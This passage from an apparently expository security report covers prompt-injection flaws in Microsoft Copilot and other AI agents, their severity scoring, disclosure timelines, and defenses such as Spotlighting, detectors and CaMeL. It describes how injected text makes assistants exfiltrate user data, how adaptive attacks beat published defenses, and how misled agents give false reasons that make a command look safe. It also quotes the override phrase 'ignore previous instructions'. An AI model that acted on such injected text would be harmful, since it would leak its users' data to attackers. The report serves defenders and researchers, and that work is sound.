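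Microsoft also labeled SearchLeak Critical, although its AI severity table rates data theft that needs a click as Important. It may have used its separate table for online services, where severity depends partly on the type of data. Of two other Copilot flaws, the one with the lower score got the higher label. The HTML preview flaw that Embrace The Red found scored 5.3 and was labeled Critical, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026). Another information leak scored 7.1 and was labeled Important, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026).

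This may explain some of the exaggerated reports about SearchLeak. ChatAI's *Microsoft Patches Critical M365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) called it a "maximum-severity" vulnerability, which is true of Microsoft's severity label, where Critical is the top level. Aviatrix, a security company, wrongly listed a CVSS score of 10 and exploitation in the wild. Microsoft's record gives a score of 6.5 and lists the flaw as not exploited. A flaw that only discloses data can't score 10, because the highest CVSS 3.1 score without any effect on integrity or availability is 8.6.

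Anyone quoting a severity should say whether it is a label or a score, and who assigned it. The vector is more useful than either because it lists the individual judgments behind the score, so a reader can see which one to question.

### Attacks that succeed only some of the time

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. This matters for prompt injection, because a model may follow an injected instruction only some of the time. It matters little for a flaw like Langflow's code-checking bug, where the same request normally has the same result each time.

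Suppose an injection succeeds in 10% of attempts and an attacker sends it to 20 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the attacker has about an 88% chance of at least one success. Seven attempts are enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
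| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts are often not independent. If an injection works in only one of ten configurations, and all 20 employees use the same configuration, the chance of a success stays at 10%. A filter that catches the first email will probably catch identical copies too. But an attacker who rewords the message after each failure may succeed more often than the table shows.

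The closest CVSS metric to a success rate is attack complexity, which is high when success depends on conditions the attacker can't control. It has only two values, so an injection that works 5% of the time and one that works 60% could both be rated high, or both low, depending on the scorer. An automated rating on vuln.today gave SearchLeak high complexity because a reliable injection is hard to write, and produced a third score, 6.8. That reasoning is doubtful because the victim's click delivered the attacker's prompt directly.

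The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SearchLeak's score was 0.08% in June, which could be mistaken for a success rate, but EPSS doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, an injection has to work at least half the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, reports must also describe problems with clear steps to fix them. The 50% threshold lets OpenAI avoid investigating flukes, but it would be a bad standard for deciding whether customers are safe. An injection with a 10% success rate would not qualify, yet it could succeed against a company with a few dozen employees.

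Testers also need enough attempts to support a claim that an attack fails. If an injection fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Sixty straight failures lower that limit to about 5%. These figures apply only to the wording, model and settings tested, so the report should include the test date.

### Proposed scoring systems for AI

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project argues that CVSS doesn't adequately cover attacks that manipulate a model through its inputs, or systems whose behavior changes after retraining. According to Starlog, AIVSS adds factors including a model's resistance to attack, the sensitivity of its data, the importance of the decisions it influences, and ethical implications such as bias.

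Some of these would help. The same injection does more harm in a hospital's system than in one that recommends films, and a base CVSS score can't reflect this. CVSS already has optional environmental metrics that let a company give more weight to confidentiality, for example, but they don't cover how important a decision is. Resistance to attack is the closest of these to a success rate, but it describes the model in general, and one injection can still work nearly every time against a well-defended model.

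Several of the other factors also describe the whole system. Two flaws in the same assistant would get similar ratings for ethics and adaptability even if one leaked a calendar entry and the other leaked every mailbox. Combining different concerns into one number makes it harder to see what needs fixing. Intigriti recommends using CVSS for injections that breach security and a different approach for harmful or biased content.

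The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security company PointGuard AI, combines five weighted metrics, including 25% for the importance of the affected systems, 20% for how easily the problem spreads and 15% for how mature the threat is. It gives observed damage more weight than worst-case possibilities. This is sensible after an incident, but a flaw that a researcher has just found would score low on exploitation because nobody has exploited it yet. That is also when a vendor most needs to know how serious the flaw could become.

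Until one of these systems is in wide use, a tester can report the CVSS vector with the measured success rate. For the support-desk assistant, an entry might read: "The score is 7.5. On December 1, the assistant returned another customer's address in 7 of 50 attempts, using five wordings." The vendor can then check the score and repeat the test, and the company can estimate what would happen if an attacker sent a hundred tickets.

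## Reporting a flaw and agreeing when to publish

A tester who finds a flaw in someone else's product has to report it to the people who can fix it and agree with them on when to publish it. If the attack depends on a language model, it may not work for the vendor even if they follow the tester's steps exactly.

### What to put in the report

If an injection worked in 7 of 50 attempts, as in the support-desk example, a vendor's engineer who tries it five times has about a 47% chance of seeing only failures. With 20 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. The report should therefore state the success rate and ask the engineer to try at least 20 times before closing the case.

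The vendor also needs to recreate the conditions of the test. A useful report includes:

- the exact text of each prompt, email or file, attached as a file because a screenshot loses hidden characters and formatting
- the product, subscription, settings and app in which the test ran, with the date, time and time zone
- the number of attempts and successes for each wording, and whether each attempt began in a new chat
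- the result of the same test without the hostile text, which shows whether that text caused the leak
- logs from the tester's own server, since a model may say it has sent data when it hasn't
- everything the victim has to do
- any conversation or request number that would help the vendor find the test in its own records

Antipov reports that the score for ReLeak's code-interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. The reason may be a correction about whether the victim has to act. CVSS gives a data-theft flaw 7.4 if the victim must do something and 8.6 if not, though other combinations of values can also give 7.4.

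Testers should save their evidence immediately, because a hosted product can change while the vendor is still investigating. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read files without recording their names in the audit log, the record of who opened what. According to his article, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft marked the case as "reproducing" on July 7. When Korman went back on July 10 to supply more evidence, Copilot already behaved differently. He also couldn't show the first accidental occurrence, because Copilot had shortened the saved chat.

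If real personal data turns up during a test, the tester should stop testing, mask the data in the report and tell the vendor what happened. The tester should also put a warning at the top of the report that it contains working injection text, because the vendor may use a language model to sort its mail and the attack could affect that model too.

### Whom to tell

The report should go to whoever can fix the faulty part. Microsoft takes reports through its Security Response Center's web portal. Open source projects usually name a private contact in their security policy, and an unfixed flaw should not be described in a public bug report. If a company is running an exposed copy of Langflow, the tester should also tell that company, which can take the server offline while the maintainers work on a fix.

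It is sometimes unclear which part is at fault. If the courier's MCP server returns text that makes the support-desk assistant leak an address, the courier, the assistant's developer and the model's maker could each blame another. The assistant's developer is usually the best first contact, because it chose how to combine the parts and can disconnect a faulty part while another company repairs it.

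A flaw can also affect products from several vendors. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security cofounder Adir Gruss worried that other companies' agents had flaws similar to EchoLeak. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish its repair before publishing, and hoped that other vendors would then "wake up". Meanwhile, it offered temporary protections to its clients who were adopting other agents.

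Waiting protected Copilot's users, but it may have left other vendors unaware of the technique for months. A tester in this position can try the attack on each vendor's product and send every affected vendor a private report on the same day. This works for a handful of vendors, but with dozens it takes a lot of time and makes a leak more likely, so a coordinator is the better choice.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It can contact vendors, pass technical details between them and set a common publication date, even if they disagree about whether the problem is a vulnerability. The six vendors that received Wiz's GhostApproval report disagreed about this, but a common date would still have let them all prepare for publication.

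If nobody replies within a week or two, the tester should try a second channel, since a spam filter may have blocked the attack text in the report. If that also fails, a coordinator can try its own contacts. The tester should keep a record of each attempt and give the vendor a publication date. There is little reason to move that date if the vendor stays silent, but it is reasonable to allow more time if the vendor explains what remains to be fixed and when it expects to finish.

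### Private reports, coordinators and brokers

| Route | Usual deadline | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private report to the vendor | Whatever the two sides agree | Few people know the details | The vendor can delay, or fix the flaw without telling anyone |
| Coordinator, such as CERT/CC | 45 days, with exceptions | One organization can deal with many vendors | More people learn of the flaw before a fix exists |
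| Broker, such as the Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | The broker pays the finder and deals with the vendor | The finder gives up much of the control over publication |
| Immediate publication | None | Users can protect themselves at once | Attackers can use the details before a fix exists |

A private report is a sensible default when the flaw affects one vendor and that vendor responds. A broker suits a finder who wants to be paid for a flaw outside any bounty program, or who doesn't want to spend months writing to the vendor.

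The Zero Day Initiative makes some details of a flaw public while it waits for a fix. *ZDI-CAN-29410* (vuln.today, 2026) copies a notice about a Flowise flaw that the broker reported on February 24, 2026, with a deadline of June 24. The notice names the product and the researcher, gives a severity score of 8.8, and shows that an attacker needs an account but no help from a victim. It doesn't identify the faulty part of Flowise. An operator who read it could have removed unnecessary accounts before the fix arrived, while an attacker would have learned little more than that Flowise had another serious flaw.

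Immediate publication makes most sense when attackers are already using a flaw and users can do something about it. A Flowise operator, for example, can disconnect a server from the internet. The case for it is weaker with a hosted product. Publishing EchoLeak early would have left customers with few choices besides turning Copilot off.

### How long Microsoft took

These are the dates for five reports about Microsoft's assistants, with ReLeak's three flaws listed separately:

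| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | June 11, 2025 |
| Audit-log gap | July 4, 2025 | August 17, 2025 | 44 | August 19, 2025 |
| Reprompt | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | 135 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | 230–260 | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | July 29–August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 28–50 | December 3, 2026 |
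| ReLeak, generated files | July 29–August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | 83–105 | December 3, 2026 |
| ReLeak, Bing images | July 29–August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 | 87–109 | December 3, 2026 |

Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the EchoLeak repair to May. Red Hot Cyber gives the exact dates for Reprompt, and Windows Central (2026) confirms the month of the report and the date of the patch. Kantra's *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (2026) gives the CoSnitch dates. Ranges appear where the exact day of a report or fix isn't public. For ReLeak, Faisal gives only the period in which Cato sent its three reports.

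All three ReLeak repairs would have met the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline. Reprompt's repair would have missed it by 15 days and CoSnitch's by at least 110. Only the audit-log repair would certainly have met a strict 45-day limit, with a day to spare.

Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the very high side for such a flaw. One reason was that this kind of attack was new, so it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further security issues in May.

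Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for CoSnitch. By December 2025, Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak and had known about Reprompt, a similar attack on the same product, for more than three months. Kantra calls the August repair the "final fix", so Microsoft may have closed parts of the attack earlier.

Installing the fixes accounts for little of these delays. Microsoft says in *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) that it releases cloud fixes as soon as they are ready and tested, without waiting for its monthly update day. Most of the time presumably went into understanding the flaws and designing and testing the fixes.

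The dates don't show a clear improvement. Microsoft fixed one of the ReLeak flaws quickly, but the other two took about as long as the shortest time EchoLeak could have taken. Anthropic took 19 to 61 days to fix the three Claude Code flaws Check Point found, which looks better, though changing when a command-line tool asks for permission may be simpler than repairing Copilot. Researchers also chose which of these cases to publish, so the table can't show either company's average.

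### Choosing the publication date

The finder should test a fix before publishing. If Aim had published EchoLeak after the April fix, it would have described an attack that Microsoft had not fully stopped. Retesting takes as many attempts as the original finding did.

Once a fix to a hosted product works, there is little reason to delay publication much longer, since customers have nothing to install. Microsoft, for example, told Korman that it would finish the audit-log fix on August 17 and that Korman could publish from August 18.

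Related flaws are an exception. Cato published its ReLeak findings together, 77 days after Microsoft fixed the code interpreter and 18 days after it fixed the last flaw. All three attacks used the same entry point, so publishing the interpreter attack in September would have helped attackers look for the other two, which still worked. But the delay gave customers less reason to search their records for signs of the first attack, and some of those records may have expired by December.

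Publication is harder to time for self-hosted software, because a new version doesn't protect operators until they install it. The finder can publish the warning and the new version number first and hold back a working demonstration for a few weeks. This gives operators of open source products only limited extra time, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed.

The reporter and the vendor should agree in writing on a publication date, who will request the CVE identifier and what happens if the details leak. The agreement should let either side publish a warning early if attackers start using the flaw. It should also cover what the vendor will tell its customers, because a vendor can fix a hosted product without customers noticing.

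### Why hosted flaws often had no CVE

The CVE system was developed around software that customers install. Administrators used an identifier to find the right update, so a flaw that the vendor had already repaired on its own servers didn't seem to need one. Microsoft quotes a 2019 rule under which a cloud flaw could receive an identifier if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve." Microsoft followed this rule and generally assigned identifiers to cloud flaws only when it wanted customers or other companies to act.

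Researchers objected to the resulting silence. In a dispute over Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, Tenable's Jimi Sebree said Microsoft had patched a flaw without notifying the company that reported it, according to TechTarget. Bob Huber, Tenable's head of research, saw a need for a way to identify cloud flaws but was much more concerned about transparency.

The CVE Program later changed its rules. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that vendors should now disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires "action or risk assessment" by someone else. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue identifiers for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act.

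Microsoft also expected some administrators to find these records a nuisance, so it added a column to its vulnerability list showing whether customers need to act. It marks the records of flaws that exist only on its servers with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which appears on the EchoLeak record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*. On May 7, 2026, Microsoft disclosed three more critical flaws in its Copilot products that it had fixed in the cloud, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026).

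An identifier is useful even when there is no update to install. Customers can use it to ask the vendor about a specific flaw, and researchers can check whether a new attack resembles an old one. But the record may arrive late or contain very little. When Cato published ReLeak, Microsoft had already repaired all three flaws, but Faisal found that two of the three identifiers were still marked "reserved", which means the number has been set aside but no full record has appeared.

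The finder's own account of a flaw can give customers details that the vendor's leaves out. Microsoft described SearchLeak in one sentence, which gave customers nothing specific to look for. Varonis, which found the flaw, advised them to search for Copilot links containing HTML or encoded text, and for unusual requests to Bing's image service, according to The Next Web. A security team could use that advice to check whether anyone had tried the attack on its company.

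### What customers lost in the audit-log case

Exploiting the audit-log flaw that Korman reported required no technical skill. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, Copilot would do so without recording the file's name in the log. The user still needed permission to read the file, but an employee who had it could read confidential material through Copilot without leaving the usual evidence.

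It could also happen by accident. Pistachio explains that Korman noticed missing entries while testing a product that relied on the log. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the problem about a year earlier, so publication alone had not got it fixed.

Korman's account suggests that Microsoft was poorly prepared to handle the report. After Korman asked why Copilot's behavior had changed, Microsoft moved the case to its next stage without explaining. It first said it issued CVE identifiers only for flaws that required customers to act, which contradicted its 2024 announcement. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that it would not issue one because it had rated the flaw Important, one level below Critical. On August 14 it told Korman it had no plans to announce the flaw.

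The repair seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the writer asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The new audit record included the files Copilot had read. This was one test, but it used the kind of request that had caused the problem.

The repair could not restore missing log entries. Suppose the appliance company's sales manager left for a competitor in July 2025, and the company checked in September whether the manager had read its confidential price list. If the log showed no access, the company might have closed the case, unless it knew about the flaw and realized that the lack of an entry proved very little.

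The company could then have checked the records of Copilot conversations that, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft also keeps in users' mailboxes for legal and compliance purposes. An investigator might recognize the prices in one of Copilot's answers even if the file's name was missing. But the company would have had no reason to look there unless it already knew the audit log was unreliable.

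Other organizations may have given regulators or courts an incomplete log. Korman gives the example of companies covered by HIPAA, the US law on health information. They may rely on Microsoft's log to show who opened patients' records.

Microsoft's policy is defensible for many minor flaws, since a notice about every repair would make the important ones hard to notice. But it was the wrong choice here because customers had past investigations and compliance reports to reconsider, even though they had no update to install. Reconsidering them is a risk assessment by someone other than the vendor, which is one of the two conditions in the CVE Program's rules. The rules use "should" rather than "must", so Microsoft could still decline.

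A short, useful notice could have given the dates when the log was unreliable, the kinds of request that caused the gap, and any other records that might fill it. Customers can ask a vendor to promise such notices in the contract, including for flaws without a CVE.

### Too many reports

AI tools have made it easier to find real flaws, but also to write reports about flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after worthless AI-written reports took up too much of their time.

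Valid reports also add to a vendor's work, especially when they duplicate earlier ones, as most of Manifold's reports on coding agents did. The vendor has to read each duplicate carefully to be sure the same fix will cover both reports.

A finder can reduce this burden by reproducing the flaw personally, checking existing advisories and sending one flaw per report. The finder should use the first two sentences of the report to explain what an attacker can do and how often the attack worked. If an AI tool wrote the attack or the explanation, a person should check every step before sending the report.

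Duplicate reports also weaken the case for long deadlines. A vendor that asks for 120 days is assuming that nobody else will find and exploit the flaw in that time. This is reasonable for an obscure flaw that took months to find, as EchoLeak did. If three researchers report the same flaw within a few weeks, attackers have probably had a fair chance of finding it too, so the vendor should fix it sooner and tell customers about any protection they can use in the meantime.

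### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The act set September 11, 2026 as the start date for its first reporting duties, more than a year before most of its other requirements take effect. These duties apply when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

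For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

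The law covers products with digital elements, which include applications that people install. A commercially supplied coding assistant or workflow builder would normally count, even if the manufacturer first sold it before the reporting duties began. Open source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely outside the law. Online services are harder to classify. The law covers remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, but generally not a website that people use on its own. An assistant built into an installed office program could therefore fall under different rules from the same assistant in a browser.

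These duties would have made little difference to the Copilot cases. A flaw that only researchers are known to have exploited doesn't trigger the 24-hour warning. The audit-log gap probably wouldn't have triggered it either, unless Microsoft had learned that someone was using it to hide access to files.

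## Fixing a flaw and checking that the fix holds

A vendor that accepts a report has to choose what to fix. Suppose a hostile attachment makes the appliance company's support-desk assistant put a customer's address into an image request. The company could screen attachments for injected instructions, switch to a model that resists them better, or stop staff browsers from loading outside images. Any of these might stop the reported attack, but only blocking the images would also stop a differently worded attachment from sending data out the same way.

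*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) calls screening and resistance probabilistic defenses because they only make an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defense, such as the image block, guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes.

### What each repair guarantees

| Repair | What it guarantees | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
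| Detect injected text | Nothing, though it blocks some attacks | False alarms on harmless text |
| Train the model to resist | Nothing, though attacks succeed less often | Training, and new tests for every new model |
| Close an exfiltration channel | Data can't leave by that route | The feature that used the route |
| Limit access | An attacker can't reach data or tools that the application lacks | Tasks that need the missing access |
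| Ask the user | Nothing happens without approval, but the user may approve an attack | Time and attention |
| Isolate code | Hostile code reaches only what the sandbox allows, if the sandbox holds | Setup work, and features that need outside files or a network |
| Keep untrusted text from choosing actions | A stranger's text can't add a step to the plan | Tasks whose steps depend on that text, and more computing |

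Microsoft uses most of these together. Its Spotlighting technique marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. The application puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between the words, or encodes the text in a form the model can decode. It also tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Spotlighting may help very little against attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of openly replacing it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that it lowered the success rate of such attacks from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and left it almost unchanged on Kimi K2.5 (17.4% without Spotlighting, 17.5% with it).

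Microsoft also screens incoming text with a classifier called Prompt Shields. It does not expect these measures to stop every injection, and it advises developers to assume that injection will happen and to contain it. After Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, for example, Microsoft blocked that route and certain untrusted links. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every flaw that researchers report. The later attacks on Copilot still got data out in other ways, so closing one channel helps much less without a complete list of the others.

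David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that a model have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. This rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, would let the support-desk assistant look up a customer's orders while reading that customer's ticket, but nobody else's.

Asking the user to approve an action works well when the user can see exactly what will happen. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user reads and sends it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes much weaker approvals. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, asked for permission to click something on a page without naming what it would click. Three coding agents showed the user their reasons for running a command, but an attacker had misled the model, so its false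 reasons made the command look safe.

Isolation depends on what a sandbox allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still send data out in an ordinary-looking message.

### Detectors and resistant models against attackers who adapt

Vendors often test a defense by replaying a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can see an attempt fail, change it and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection or jailbreaks this way. Most of these defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

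Four of the defenses were detectors. An automated search beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor, in over 90% of cases, and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would usually lack. But the researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with less feedback, still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

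Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones against newer models. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites and tested them on seven models. They first used the injections unchanged, then made up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text after each failure.

| Defense or model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Tested by |
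| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | Chen and colleagues |

The two studies used different tasks, so the defenses in one can't be ranked against those in the other. Within the browser study, GPT-5.5 did best against fixed attacks, but Claude Sonnet 5 was much harder to beat once the attacker adapted, so a buyer who compared only the fixed results would have picked the model that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

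Success rates also varied with the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of cases where the attacker only wanted to change the answer, and in 7.90% of cases where the attacker wanted to change something in the application.

False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for injections, it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A much smaller detector that they trained for the job wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the page's format.

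The same study found that a model may follow an injection during a task even though it flags that injection when asked to look for one. This was true in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task. Screening a page in a separate step may therefore catch attacks that the agent doing the task would follow.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that detectors are better at catching the attacks most likely to work, which might have made them useful despite their misses. Two detectors in production use missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that hijacked a small model, and the attacks they missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

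The best models of late 2026 resist prompt injection much better, at least when people write the attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker in which sixteen AI agents shared notes on what had worked and made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

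Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, resisted attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), each resisted in one. The test was harsher than real use in some respects, because Google's defenses outside the model were off and the attacker wanted only a harmless, irrelevant action, which a model might be less likely to refuse than a theft.

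Attackers improved along with the models. Weaker Gemini models almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but another copy of Gemini 4 Argon did so in 13 scenarios. Any report of a low attack success rate should therefore include the date and describe the attacker, because a stronger attacker may get a different result against the same defense.

### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text from choosing actions

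Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL on the assumption that injected text will sometimes fool a model, so they arranged the application so that a fooled model can't act. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use one model to plan and another to read untrusted text.

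*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains the design with a small example. A worker wants to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3 p.m.

1. A privileged model reads the worker's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and attaches labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
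3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools. A hidden instruction in the chat could make it return the wrong address, but could not make it send anything or add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as coming from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the action, the values and their labels, and then allows or refuses the action.

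The policy in the last step has to trade security against usefulness. If it refuses every address from an untrusted source, an attacker can't redirect the message, but the worker can't reach Bob either. If it allows such addresses, the attacker may choose who learns about the meeting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically what designs like this guarantee, and the policy in its email example has the same gap. It ensures that untrusted text can't affect the subject or body of an email, but guarantees nothing about a recipient whose address came from that text.

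The tests in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* show how much the labels add. Its attacks don't give the model instructions. They disguise a stranger's text as trusted data, for example by making a comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. The agents all used GPT-5.2:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added defense | 49.1% | 86.5% |
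| CaMeL's two models, without labels or policies | 25.0% | Not given |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | 23.1% | Not given |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Normal tracking did little because of a bug in CaMeL's software. When the quarantined model extracted a value, the software lost the label that marked it as untrusted, so the policies did not block it. A design's security guarantee holds only if the code implements it correctly, so the code has to be tested.

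Strict tracking stopped every attack but also more than half of the ordinary work. *AgentSys* (2026) found a similar tradeoff, with no successful attacks but about 30% of ordinary tasks completed. It reports a better balance for its own design. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defenses that only add a prompt or a filter, partly because the model has to write a whole program.

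The loss of usefulness seems to shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran CaMeL without data policies, so these figures leave out much of the loss of usefulness that strict tracking causes.

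Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that an attack could succeed even when CaMeL protected each agent separately. In one test, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarized it and passed the summary to a third agent that sends messages. The summary included an attacker's text from the database. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator as trusted instructions, so it wrote the attacker's text into its own plan and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

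The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate routes for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. Average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were a fixed set and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even with no added defense. The design is better evidence because it keeps the attacker's text away from the model that plans.

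Other researchers have extended CaMeL. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can find a path through the plan that skips the approval and ask the model to rewrite the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached that step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents retained up to 57% of their normal performance. An attacker could still influence which of the planned branches the agent took, for example by making the screen falsely show that a condition was true.

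### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because a language model doesn't separate data from instructions. Detecting attacks, marking outside text and training models to prefer instructions are all attempts to add that separation afterward. He therefore warned against any product advertised as stopping prompt injection, and suggested that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

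Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind much of the web without protecting them. David C also fears a similar wave of breaches now that companies are adding language models to most kinds of software.

Parameterized queries keep a value away from the place where the database looks for commands, so the database doesn't have to recognize attacks. CaMeL does the same for an agent's actions, because the model that chooses the actions never sees untrusted text. It then matters much less whether a model can tell data from instructions, and developers can prove things about the surrounding software that they can't prove about the model.

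The reply covers actions better than content. A stranger's email can still make the quarantined model write a false summary or pick out the wrong address, and no policy can check whether a summary is true. Some jobs also require an assistant to act on what it reads, such as following a customer's instructions for returning a kettle. The more freedom a designer gives the assistant to do this, the weaker the guarantee.

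The two positions are closer than they appear. David C recommends safeguards outside the model and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on them. Both positions are compatible with a vendor promising that a stranger's email can't make its assistant send mail, but neither supports a promise that the email can't affect what the assistant writes.

### Removing code evaluation instead of blocking bad code

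Ordinary software flaws can be fixed completely, but developers don't always do this. Suppose the appliance company's shop lets staff enter a discount as a formula, such as the price times 0.9, and runs the formula as Python. Someone enters a formula that reads the server's files. The quick fix is a blocklist that rejects formulas containing commands that open files.

An attacker can get past a blocklist by finding one dangerous command, or one way of writing it, that the developer missed. Flowise's blocklist failed this way several times. David C warns of a similar weakness in filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

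A better repair is to stop running the formula as code. The developer can write a small parser that accepts only numbers, the word "price" and the four arithmetic operations. An attacker could still write a formula that sets an absurd price, which a simple limit can prevent, but couldn't write one that opens a file. The parser is also easier to test than a blocklist, because the list of what it should accept is short, while nobody can list everything a blocklist should reject.

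Requiring a login before the application evaluates code is also a weaker fix. Langflow added this requirement to fix its code-checking flaw, but logged-in users could still run commands more than a year later. Workflow builders have to run users' code, so their developers can't remove the evaluation. The best available repair is to isolate it.

### A procedure for checking a fix

For example, the company has blocked outside images to stop the support desk's image leak, and a tester wants to know whether the fix works.

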